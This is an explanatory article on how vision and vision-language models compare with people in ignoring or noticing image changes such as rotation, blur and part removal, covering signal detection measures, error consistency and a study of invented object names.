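# Do vision models and people ignore the same changes in an image?

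## What it means to ignore a change in an image, and how people and models are compared

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns a label such as "dog", a score, or an answer in words. Many recent ones are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together. Most VLMs answer in text, while some, such as CLIP, score how well an image and a text match. Developers use vision models for medical images, driving and documents, where the same thing can appear at odd angles, in bad light or out of focus. A useful model has to give the same answer despite these differences, but change its answer when the thing itself changes. People do this with little effort. Experiments use a few basic terms and measures to test whether models ignore and respond to the same changes as people.

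Invariance means giving the same response before and after a change to the image, and sensitivity means giving a different one. For example, suppose someone rotates a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn by a quarter turn, blurs it a little, recolours the dog blue and paints in a fifth leg. People still answer "a dog" after every edit when asked what animal the picture shows, so their response is invariant to all four. When asked how many legs the dog has, they change their answer only after the fifth leg is added.

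Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) formally defined the distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. In their definition, an oracle *o*, such as a human judge, assigns every image *x* to a class. A change Δx is a "nuisance" if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and "semantic" if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). A classifier can therefore fail by reacting to a nuisance or by not reacting to a semantic change. Their oracle only sorts images into classes, which is too narrow for a model that answers questions. A broader notion is a meaning-preserving change, after which people still give the same answer to the question at hand. People and the model can each keep or change their answer, which gives four possible outcomes.

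| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People's answer stays the same** | Both ignore the change | Only the model reacts |
| **People's answer changes** | Only people react (excessive invariance) | Both notice the change |

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a model reacted to a change that people ignored. The experimenters trained an image classifier to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting line segments. It got 99.95% right, against 88.4% for people. When the experimenters changed the colour of the lines, the classifier fell almost to chance, whereas people who saw white lines instead of black ones still scored 90.5%. Adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to alter a model's answer but not a person's,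 are another example. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the opposite case, in which a model ignores a change that people notice. They built images that showed plainly different things, yet a classifier returned exactly the same probabilities for all of its 1,000 classes. Model metamers, artificial images that produce nearly the same internal activity in a model as a given natural image, can also be examples of this case.

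The table doesn't show whether people's and models' answers agree or are correct. If the fifth leg moves a person's count from four to five and a model's from four to three, both have noticed the change but they still disagree. A model that calls the dog a cat before and after rotation is invariant, though wrong both times. Accuracy is a poor measure of invariance for the same reason. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted pictures within their frames and asked a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about them. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. The drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 76 right answers, not all of these 1,312 changes.

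### Three standards of "the same"

Two images may count as the same because nobody can tell them apart, because they belong to the same category, or because the question asked has the same correct answer for both. The edits to the dog show how much these standards differ.

| Edit | Can people see the difference? | Still a dog? | A question whose answer stays | A question whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
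| Quarter turn | Yes | Yes | What animal is this? | Is the dog upright? |
| Blur | Yes, unless very slight | Yes, unless very heavy | Is the dog indoors? | Can you read the tag on its collar? |
| Blue coat | Yes | Yes | How many legs has it? | What colour is it? |
| Fifth leg | Yes, on a careful look | Yes | What colour is it? | How many legs has it? |

Two images that nobody can tell apart also meet the other two standards, same category and same answer. Other changes can preserve the category or the answer without preserving both. The five-legged dog is still a dog, but its leg count has changed. If a cat replaces the dog, the category changes, but the answer to "how many animals are on the lawn?" is still one.

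Categories can also be broad or narrow, from "animal" to "dog" to "spaniel" to "this particular spaniel", and a change can alter the narrow category without altering the broad one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 VLMs whether two side-by-side photographs of wild animals showed the same individual. The hardest pairs showed either different individuals that looked as alike as possible or one individual that looked as different as possible in the two photographs. Seventeen of the models did worse than chance on these pairs, which is consistent with judging by overall appearance rather than by the stripes or spots that identify an individual.

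The same model can look nearly perfect or useless depending on what the experimenter asks it to do. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs pairs of images, some of which were a picture and its rotated copy. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B always picked the right name for the main object from a list of seven. But when asked "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?", it scored 50.25%, about the same as guessing (50%), because it answered "no" to nearly everything. The model is invariant to rotation when it names the objects in these photographs. A claim of invariance is unclear unless it says what the model was asked.

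### Where in a model an invariance can sit

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, roughly one list for each small patch. A connecting layer converts these lists into the numerical format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and generates the answer piece by piece. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a current example. Its connecting layer merges the features of each two-by-two block of patches into a single unit, and the first stage of training adjusts only this layer. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

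The model's answer may change even if the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for the upright dog and the rotated one, because the later parts can magnify the small difference that remains. The encoder's numbers may also reflect the fifth leg while the language model still outputs "four", the usual number for a dog. But if the encoder returned identical numbers at every depth for four legs and five, no later part could recover the difference.

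Qiu and colleagues looked for the first pattern by measuring how similar several encoders' outputs were for a handwritten or printed character and its rotated copy. Similarity was high up to about 30 degrees and declined beyond that. The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept relatively high similarity even at larger angles, yet the full model recognised only about 2% of rotated copies as such. They conclude that the encoder seems to retain an invariance that disappears once the language model processes its output. This inference needs some care, because similarity between a letter and its rotated copy helps only to the extent that two different letters are less similar. An encoder that discarded the angle altogether would also be no use for a question about rotation.

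More direct evidence comes from *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which tested two VLMs on the colour, material or shape of objects. The team trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to detect whether evidence for the right answer was present when the model answered wrongly. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's (lower bound 61.0%). A probe can pick up accidental cues, and the lower bounds rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the experimenters make the evidence more or less visible. But the probe was probably not picking up only noise, because increasing the model's attention to the relevant part of the image corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

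Wani and colleagues found many cases in which an edit to the image changed the model's internal numbers a lot but left its answer the same. Invariance of the answer and invariance of the encoder are therefore separate findings, and neither implies the other.

### Putting the question to people and to models

The methods for comparing observers come largely from psychophysics, which measures how perception changes as an experimenter varies a stimulus in controlled steps. Its main method is forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) analysed experiments in which people saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The networks had 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get one for "dog", and did the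 same for the other categories.

Experimenters can test a VLM in much the same way. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) uses a memory task in which the model outputs one of two labels, match or non-match, and records the probability of each. Unlike people's button presses, these probabilities are graded. For example, a model's preference for "dog" over "cat" may shrink steadily as the blur increases, long before its answer changes.

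Rating scales capture some of that gradation in people's judgments. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had participants move a slider from 0 to 100 for each possible answer and then rate their confidence separately. The confidence rating matters because a slider at 50 can mean either "moderately similar" or "no idea".

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, explain that showing an image for 200 milliseconds allows the eyes a single fixation. Visual noise immediately follows the image to limit feedback within the brain, and participants must respond quickly so that their responses reflect perception rather than deliberation. Brief viewing reduces people's accuracy surprisingly little in simple object recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation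 of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), accuracy after 100 milliseconds was within 92% of accuracy after two seconds. Harder judgements need longer viewing, as in *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020), where people made two-way choices about whether someone in a photograph was, for example, drinking or sitting. They scored between about 72% and 80% after 50 milliseconds and above 90% after 800.

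### Telling discrimination from a habit of answering

Someone who answers "yes" to every pair scores 50% on a balanced test and has discriminated nothing. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes". Suppose the question is whether a second photograph shows the dog with an extra leg. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when it does. The false-alarm rate F is the share of "yes" answers when it does not, for instance when someone has only rotated the picture. Then

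d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first quantity, d' ("d-prime"), is discriminability. The second is the response criterion.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model behind these formulas for a memory task. Each trial produces some amount of internal evidence. The evidence follows one bell curve when the true answer is "yes" and another, equally wide, when it is "no", and the centres of the two curves are d' apart. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds the criterion. An observer with a positive c is reluctant to say "yes", and one with a negative c is eager to. If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers usually first add 0.5 to each response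 count and 1 to each number of trials.

An observer with a hit rate (H) of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.16 has a d' of about 2, and so does one with H = 0.50 and F = 0.023. On a balanced test, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. The whole gap comes from the second observer's caution about reporting a change (c is about 1).

Real models can have similar accuracy but different sensitivity (d'). On rotated handwritten characters, Qiu and colleagues report accuracies of 76.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75.6% for GPT-5.2, two commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. Gemini accepted 55.1% of rotated copies and 1.3% of different characters; GPT-5.2 accepted 70.2% and 19.1%. Those rates give a d' of about 2.35 for Gemini and 1.40 for GPT-5.2, with criteria of 1.05 and 0.17. Gemini separated the two kinds of pair much better, but its accuracy was barely higher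 because it answered "no" too often.

### Agreement on individual images

Two observers can match in accuracy, d' and criterion and still fail on different pictures. Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if it performs as well as people and human-like if it also shares their pattern of errors and doubts. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for comparing people with networks, measures part of this. It is the extent to which two observers err on the same images, beyond the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. If the observers are right with probabilities p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

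expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

of the images, and error consistency is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, and are both right or both wrong on 76%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They are both wrong on 8 of every 100 images, compared with 4 expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two equally accurate observers behave as if one copied the other's response on a fraction of trials equal to kappa, here 25%, and responded independently on the rest.

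Kappa is undefined when both observers are perfect and zero when exactly one of them is. Unequal accuracy also limits how high it can go. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.15, however similar they are in other respects. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials the confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in earlier work. When they reanalysed published comparisons, that gap held up, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so calling a dog a wolf counts the same as calling it a teapot. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two observers can have a high kappa even if they reach the same mistakes in quite different ways.

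People do not agree perfectly with each other, so nobody can expect a model to agree perfectly with them. The standard for judging a model's agreement with people is therefore the agreement among people themselves, called the human noise ceiling. Comparing a model with this ceiling is much more informative than reporting its kappa alone. Wichmann and Geirhos report that among 52 networks from 2021 and earlier, even the best reached only about half of the error consistency that people reached with one another.

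The ceiling depends on how researchers compute it. If each person independently gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two people agree on 82% of trials, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with each of them on 90%. The model would exceed a ceiling based on agreement between two people, even though it is no more humanlike than they are. Official answer keys can't replace human data either. When Ying and colleagues tested 117 people on nine text benchmarks, the participants' answers matched the supposedly correct label only 69.7% of the time on average.

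### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and models may behave differently because of the test, not because of how they see. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises three conditions that the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed for comparing them: machines should be limited as people are, people should be limited as machines are, and the task should fit whoever is taking it. Funke and colleagues showed that the third condition can decide the result. They found that a network's recognition of objects in cropped photographs fails as sharply as people's, but at different crops. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object, then cropped slightly further. At that last step, people's recognition rate dropped by 0.71 and the machines' by only 0.14, which seemed to show that machines lacked features that human vision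 relies on. When Funke and colleagues chose the crops by a network's performance instead, its recognition rate dropped by 0.99.

Viewing time is a harder problem because models have no natural equivalent. Showing an image for a fifth of a second works well for studying rapid recognition but poorly for counting legs, since people may well miss a fifth leg at a glance that they would notice with more time. The human answer used as the standard therefore depends on how long the experimenters let people look. For a VLM that produces a worked answer in text, people who can take their time are arguably the better comparison.

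Instructions also matter, because "the same" can have any of the meanings above. Qiu and colleagues told models to ignore size when comparing characters of different sizes, but their rotation question had no such instruction. Human participants can often guess what an experimenter means, but a model may guess differently. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* that harmless rewordings of a question changed VLMs' answers, as did shifting the image by a few pixels. If rewording the question would also have changed a model's answer, a changed answer after an image edit is weak evidence about the model's vision.

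Changing the prompt can make a model more likely to say "yes" without improving its discrimination. When Qiu and colleagues added two labelled examples to the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from accepting 6% of rotated Malayalam characters to accepting 51%, and from accepting 2% of wrong characters to accepting 34%. Its d' was about 0.5 before and 0.4 after, so the examples made it no better at telling the pairs apart, though the test covered only a few dozen characters from one script. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the same tendency in language models that judge texts, where reordering the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16. The criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a study that tries a single prompt cannot separate their effects.

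The answer categories can also affect whether a test detects a change in a model's response. If blur makes a model mistake the spaniel for a terrier, a test with 16 broad categories records "dog" both times and counts the model as invariant. A test with a thousand fine categories records an error.

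## Altered objects with a newly taught name

An invented word has no agreed meaning, so anyone who learns it from a single example has to decide which other things it covers. Psychologists studying how children learn words have long shown a child an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects are daxes. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to compare people with VLMs. The study gave an object an invented name, altered the object step by step, and asked how far the name still applied. This is the most direct test so far of whether people and models ignore the same changes, because both saw the same images and answered the same question.

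The team's Novel Visual References Dataset (NVRD) contains 19,176 images based on 90 objects. Thirty are known things, such as a chair, a tree frog and a corkscrew. Another 30 combine known things, such as a boar merged with a toaster, or a lion with bird feathers. The last 30 are fully novel objects that the team designed from lists of silhouettes, materials, structures, surface details and colours. One has a mushroom-like canopy, a spout and stout legs. The team gave every object an invented name, even the known ones, so the chair is called a "blomwich".

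The team altered the objects in 11 ways. Ordinary software made five of the alterations: visual noise, rescaling, pixelation, JPEG compression and colour shifts. For the other six, the team used two of Google's image generators to add parts, remove parts, deform the shape, coarsen the artistic style, or supply a new texture or background. Most alterations build up over as many as 20 levels, so the level 5 image is the level 4 image altered once more. At level 10 of part addition, an object should have at least ten extra parts. For textures and backgrounds, software instead blends the new one in gradually, so level 10 of 20 is an even mixture of old and new.

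In the main comparison, each model received an image of the original object with its invented name, followed by an image of an altered version. It then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether both images could be called by that name. The five VLMs were the open models Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B and Molmo2 8B, and the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty native English speakers answered the same question about 80 image pairs each. Three people rated each of the 800 pairs, which gives 2,400 judgements. Participants spent just under seven minutes on the task, or about five seconds per pair.

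### Which alterations matter most

The alterations affected people's and models' ratings in much the same order. Adding and removing parts lowered ratings fastest, followed by deforming the shape and coarsening the style. Colour and background mattered least, except that Molmo2 rated strongly recoloured objects below 5. This order fits people's well-known tendency to extend a name to objects with the same shape rather than the same texture or colour.

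Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures this kind of agreement. It replaces each observer's ratings with their ranks and, if there are no ties, equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Tür and colleagues averaged the ratings for seven alterations at eight levels each, then correlated the 56 human averages with each model's.

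| Model | All 56 averages | Parts added | Parts removed | Shape deformed | Style coarsened | Texture changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Idefics3 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

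The overall correlations do not depend on any single alteration, since they stayed between 0.69 and 0.93 whichever one the team left out. The correlations in the columns for single alterations are much less certain because each is calculated from only eight averages. With so few, ρ has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only 12 of the 25 do. A correlation may also be low because the averages barely differ. GPT-4o mini, the best model overall, reached only 0.25 for backgrounds, probably because a new background hardly changes anyone's rating at any level.

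The overall figures also somewhat overstate the agreement between models and people, because they combine agreement about which alterations matter with agreement that heavier alterations matter more than lighter ones. An observer who noticed only that images differ more from the original at each level would still get a positive correlation.

### The same order with a different cut-off

By level 10, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree") for part removal and shape deformation, while most models' ratings were still between 4 ("neutral") and 6 ("agree"). For colour and texture, people and models gave similar ratings. Tür and colleagues call the models' behaviour over-generalisation, meaning that they apply a name to things that people would no longer call by it. This is a form of excessive invariance. The models do eventually reject the name, but at stronger alterations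 than people do. Their ratings for part removal fell to between 1 and 2 at the strongest levels.

Rank correlation can be high despite such a gap, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, not on where they lie on the scale. The invented ratings below show this for five altered versions of one object.

| Alteration | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
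| New colour | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| New texture | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Deformed shape | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Missing parts | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| **Rank correlation with people** | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Versions rated below 4** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model A ranks the five versions in the same order as people but accepts all of them, whereas people reject two. Model B gets the order partly wrong (the squared rank differences sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5) but rejects the same two versions as people. Model A is therefore better for sorting images by how badly they have been altered, and model B is better for deciding whether an image still shows the same kind of object.

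AI models that grade other material show the same split between how they rank items and how severely they score them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, had 16 VLMs score physical errors in generated videos. Some models scored the errors much more severely than others, but the more severe half of the models agreed with people's rankings almost as well as the less severe half, and vice versa. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges scored AI agents' work on scientific requests, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 but mean scores ranging from 5.37 to 6.38. The VLM judge in *ImagenWorld* (2026) is closer to the case of the altered objects. Its ratings of generated images mostly agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another, but it was too lenient about visible defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

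Raising model A's cut-off from 4 to 6 would correct for its different use of the scale, and it would then reject the same two versions as people. This is useful only if a model's ratings predict what it does with the name, and Tür and colleagues found that they often do not. In a separate task, they showed each model the original object with its invented name, among four captioned photographs of other things, and had it complete a caption for the altered version. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and its use of the invented name was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 0.35 and 0.45 for the three open models, and lowest, at 0.29, for GPT-4o mini, whose ratings came closest to people's order.

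### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

A single new cut-off would also fail because people seem to change theirs from object to object. By the last level, people rated altered novel objects two points lower on average than altered known ones. The models rated the two groups of objects almost the same.

Tür and colleagues suggest that the difference may be explained by psychological essentialism, the hypothesis that people think members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are, however they look. Someone who learns that a tree frog is called a "blomwich" can take the word as another name for tree frogs, and a tree frog that has lost a leg is still a tree frog. With a fully novel object, people have only its appearance to go on, so every alteration makes them less sure that it is the same kind of thing. On this account, models mainly track visual similarity, which works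 the same way for familiar and unfamiliar objects.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The team noticed that the image generators altered novel objects easily but had difficulty altering known ones, perhaps because the generators tended to preserve things they had seen in training. A novel object at level 10 may therefore have changed more than a frog at level 10, and people may have responded to that larger change. The models' flat ratings are weak evidence against this, because most were bunched near the top of the scale, where a real difference between the images could easily be hidden.

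Even if the images had changed equally, people might not be relying on a hidden nature. They know from experience how much frogs and chairs vary, but one picture of a novel object doesn't show how much its kind varies. Essentialism more specifically predicts that people should keep the new name longer for the altered frog than for the altered chair, because earlier psychological work found that people are more likely to think an animal keeps its identity through surface changes than an artefact does. The 30 known objects include about 20 animals and 10 artefacts, and the code released with *Would you still call this Dax?* includes a file of the participants' ratings, which would allow at least a rough test.

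Whether a model already knew an object barely affected how broadly it applied the invented name in its ratings, but did affect whether it used that name in captions. In the caption task, all five models used the invented name least for known objects and most for novel ones. GPT-4o mini strongly preferred the ordinary word, such as "tree frog". Children likewise resist a second name for something they can already name.

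### One name for two unrelated objects

The models might give high ratings because they agree with whatever they are asked. To check this, Tür and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL on 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects, such as a chair and one of the novel objects. The right rating for these pairs is 1 or 2. The model's most common rating was 3, and it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. Each human participant also saw five pairs of unrelated images as an attention check, and every participant disagreed every time.

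If a rating of 6 or more counts as "yes", Qwen2-VL's false-alarm rate on unrelated objects is at least 30%. Part of its apparent over-generalisation therefore comes from a tendency to agree. That tendency cannot explain all of it, because the model still rated most unrelated objects lower than mildly altered ones, and its ratings followed people's order fairly well. The check did not cover GPT-4o mini or Gemini, so how readily they agree is unknown.

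The question may encourage agreement. It asked whether both images *could* be called a blomwich, and taken literally, an invented word could name anything. People evidently understood what the experimenters meant. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct question. The researchers gave models three examples of a new category, all with the same shape and colour, and asked for a yes or no on whether a new object belonged to it. The new object matched the examples in shape alone or colour alone. When the researchers described the objects in words, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name at all, which is the opposite of over-generalising. The two results do not contradict each other, because this study used different models and toy shapes, and this condition had no pictures. They suggest that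 how far a model extends a new name depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks.

A general readiness to agree does not explain why most of Qwen2-VL's misplaced 6s came when the second picture showed a fully novel object. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers had VLMs pick, from four candidates, the shape that matched a reference. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time for common shapes such as stars and circles, but only 57.1% of the time for random squiggles (guessing gives 25%). Yet comparing the model's internal numbers for the squiggles directly gave the right match 86.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that VLMs tend to turn what they see into words and then compare the words. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved their accuracy, and training them on the matching task itself improved it more.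 If Qwen2-VL works the same way, it may treat two objects it has no words for as more alike than they look.

### Flaws in the images

Tür and colleagues checked 100 pairs of images from neighbouring levels by hand and judged 18 to be faulty. In these pairs, the generator had either not made the edit properly or had changed something else as well, for instance by adding a part while removing another. Such faults can build up where each image is made from the one before. If 18% of steps go wrong independently, only about 14% of sequences reach level 10 without a fault (0.82¹⁰). "Level 10" is therefore a rough measure of how much an object has changed, and some of the effect of removing parts may come from changes in shape.

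These faults cannot easily explain why the models were more lenient than people, because both rated the same images. They are a bigger problem for comparisons between alterations or between kinds of object. The instructions for the style sequence run from a polished digital painting at level 1, through a crude rendering in two or three colours at level 10, to a blank white image at level 20. So low ratings late in that sequence show only that observers will not apply the name to a nearly empty picture.

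Google's Gemini image models made the pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked at each step that the edit was clearly visible, with up to ten further attempts if it was not. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models tested, so the dataset may favour changes it can see, which could have raised its agreement with people. The effect is unlikely to be large, since GPT-4o mini had no part in checking the images and agreed with people's order just as well.

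### Larger and newer models

All five models are small or inexpensive, and by late 2026 they are well behind the best available. The three open ones have only seven or eight billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that stronger models would do better. The two commercial models matched people's order more closely than the open ones, whose ratings were the most tightly bunched at the top of the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that judged whether comments were hateful. All nine models in its main comparison applied the label more readily than the median person, but across a larger set, more capable models tended to apply it more sparingly (a correlation of 0.52). However, that task used text and a familiar concept rather than a new one.

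*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) tested larger models on a related problem. The models saw an object built from two to six simple shapes, then a second view of it, moved or turned as a whole. In half the cases, some of the shapes had also shifted relative to the rest. A human evaluator spotted every change, but no model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly better than chance. Most had no strong bias towards answering "same" or "different", so a tendency to agree cannot explain their errors; they failed to tell the objects apart. The same failure may also have raised some ratings at the lower levels of NVRD, though it is a less likely explanation for the ratings of an object with ten extra limbs.

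Nobody appears to have repeated the NVRD experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest test is the Gavagai Benchmark, which Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) introduced in *What Makes a Gavagai?*. A model is given one example of a new concept and a few counterexamples, and must decide whether other images fit the concept. The main test uses generated animals that differ in shape, texture and pattern, and one of these features defines each concept. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of members accepted and the share of non-members rejected, so a model that accepts everything gets 0.5.

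Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886, while most of the small open models scored close to 0.5. The best current models can therefore withhold a new name from things that resemble the original, which a model that agreed with everything could not do. But they had more help than the models in the NVRD experiment. Counterexamples showed where the concept ended, and the instructions listed the three features and stated that only one mattered. Ogata and colleagues report that both models did substantially worse when they weren't told which features to consider. The correct answers also came from a fixed rule, not people's judgements, so a high score does not show that a model would stop using the name at the same point as a person who had seen only one example.

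## Rotated, resized and rearranged objects

Turning a photograph on its side, shrinking a letter or spreading out a row of coins changes the image a good deal, but the object, the letter and the number of coins stay the same. Experimenters usually test such changes by asking whether two images show the same thing. If the right answer is mostly "yes", a model that answers "yes" whatever the images show looks invariant, and a model that rarely answers "yes" looks unable to recognise a match. Either impression can be wrong, so a study also has to measure how the model answers when the two images show different things.

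### Rotated pictures and characters

Qiu and colleagues' SERGE benchmark contains 800 pictures from seven categories, such as dogs, guitars and houses. A quarter are photographs, and the rest are paintings, cartoons and sketches. It also has 52 printed English letters, 52 handwritten ones, and 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, taken from an older dataset called Omniglot. The scripts range from widely known ones, such as Greek, to rare ones, such as Glagolitic, an old Slavic script.

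The team paired each image with a rotated copy of itself or of another image, and asked whether the second image could be a rotation of the first. They rotated the pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. The table shows the percentage of rotated copies of the same image that each model accepted as matches.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Printed English letters | Characters from 50 scripts |
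|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 53.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3 | 14.5 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2 | 5.7 | 31.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

All six models named the main object correctly in every photograph and in at least 94% of the sketches, including the rotated ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise what a picture shows and use this as a shortcut. On this view, they have little grasp of geometry to rely on when a picture shows nothing familiar.

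Naming was easy in SERGE because the models chose from a list of seven very different things, so their near-perfect scores don't show that they can name any object at any angle. On a harder test, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that even the most robust of five vision networks fell from 100% on upright objects to 70.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time clearly did better.

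Non-matching pairs were also much easier for photographs than for characters. The second photograph showed a different scene, and no model accepted one as a match. A model could pass by noticing the same dog on the same lawn, without working out any rotation. Characters are all black strokes on white, so they are harder to tell apart. A few "wrong" answers may be defensible, because a printed N looks much like a Z after a quarter turn, and in Canadian syllabic scripts, three of which are in Omniglot, rotating a sign changes its vowel.

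### How much of the failure is reluctance to say "yes"

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as already mentioned, are about equally accurate on the 50 scripts but differ in discriminability:

GPT-5.2: d' = z(0.7019) − z(0.1909) = 0.53 + 0.87 = 1.40

Gemini 2.5 Pro: d' = z(0.5510) − z(0.0131) = 0.13 + 2.22 = 2.35

An observer with no bias towards either answer (c = 0) would get a proportion Φ(d'/2) of a balanced test right, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. This gives 76% for GPT-5.2 and 88% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 already reaches this accuracy, whereas Gemini falls 11 percentage points short because it answers "yes" too rarely. The next table shows the same calculation for the six main models and for two open models that Qiu and colleagues tested separately.

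| Model | True matches accepted (%) | Different characters accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | d' | c | Accuracy if c were 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 1.3 | 76.9 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 88 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 13.5 | 0.25 | 56.6 | 1.71 | 1.95 | 80 |
| Molmo2-8B | 41.3 | 3.1 | 69.1 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2 | 19.1 | 75.6 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.1 | 0.04 | 51.0 | 1.31 | 2.70 | 74 |
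| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.5 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 0.98 | −0.71 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 54.2 | 0.52 | 1.36 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 50.7 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 60 |

Qwen3-VL-30B tends to reject pairs, so its accuracy is not far above guessing, but as measured by d' it separates the two kinds of pair better than GPT-5.2 does. The two Qwen2.5 models also tend to reject pairs, but their d' is so low that a neutral criterion would not help them much. InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast, accepts most pairs of either kind.

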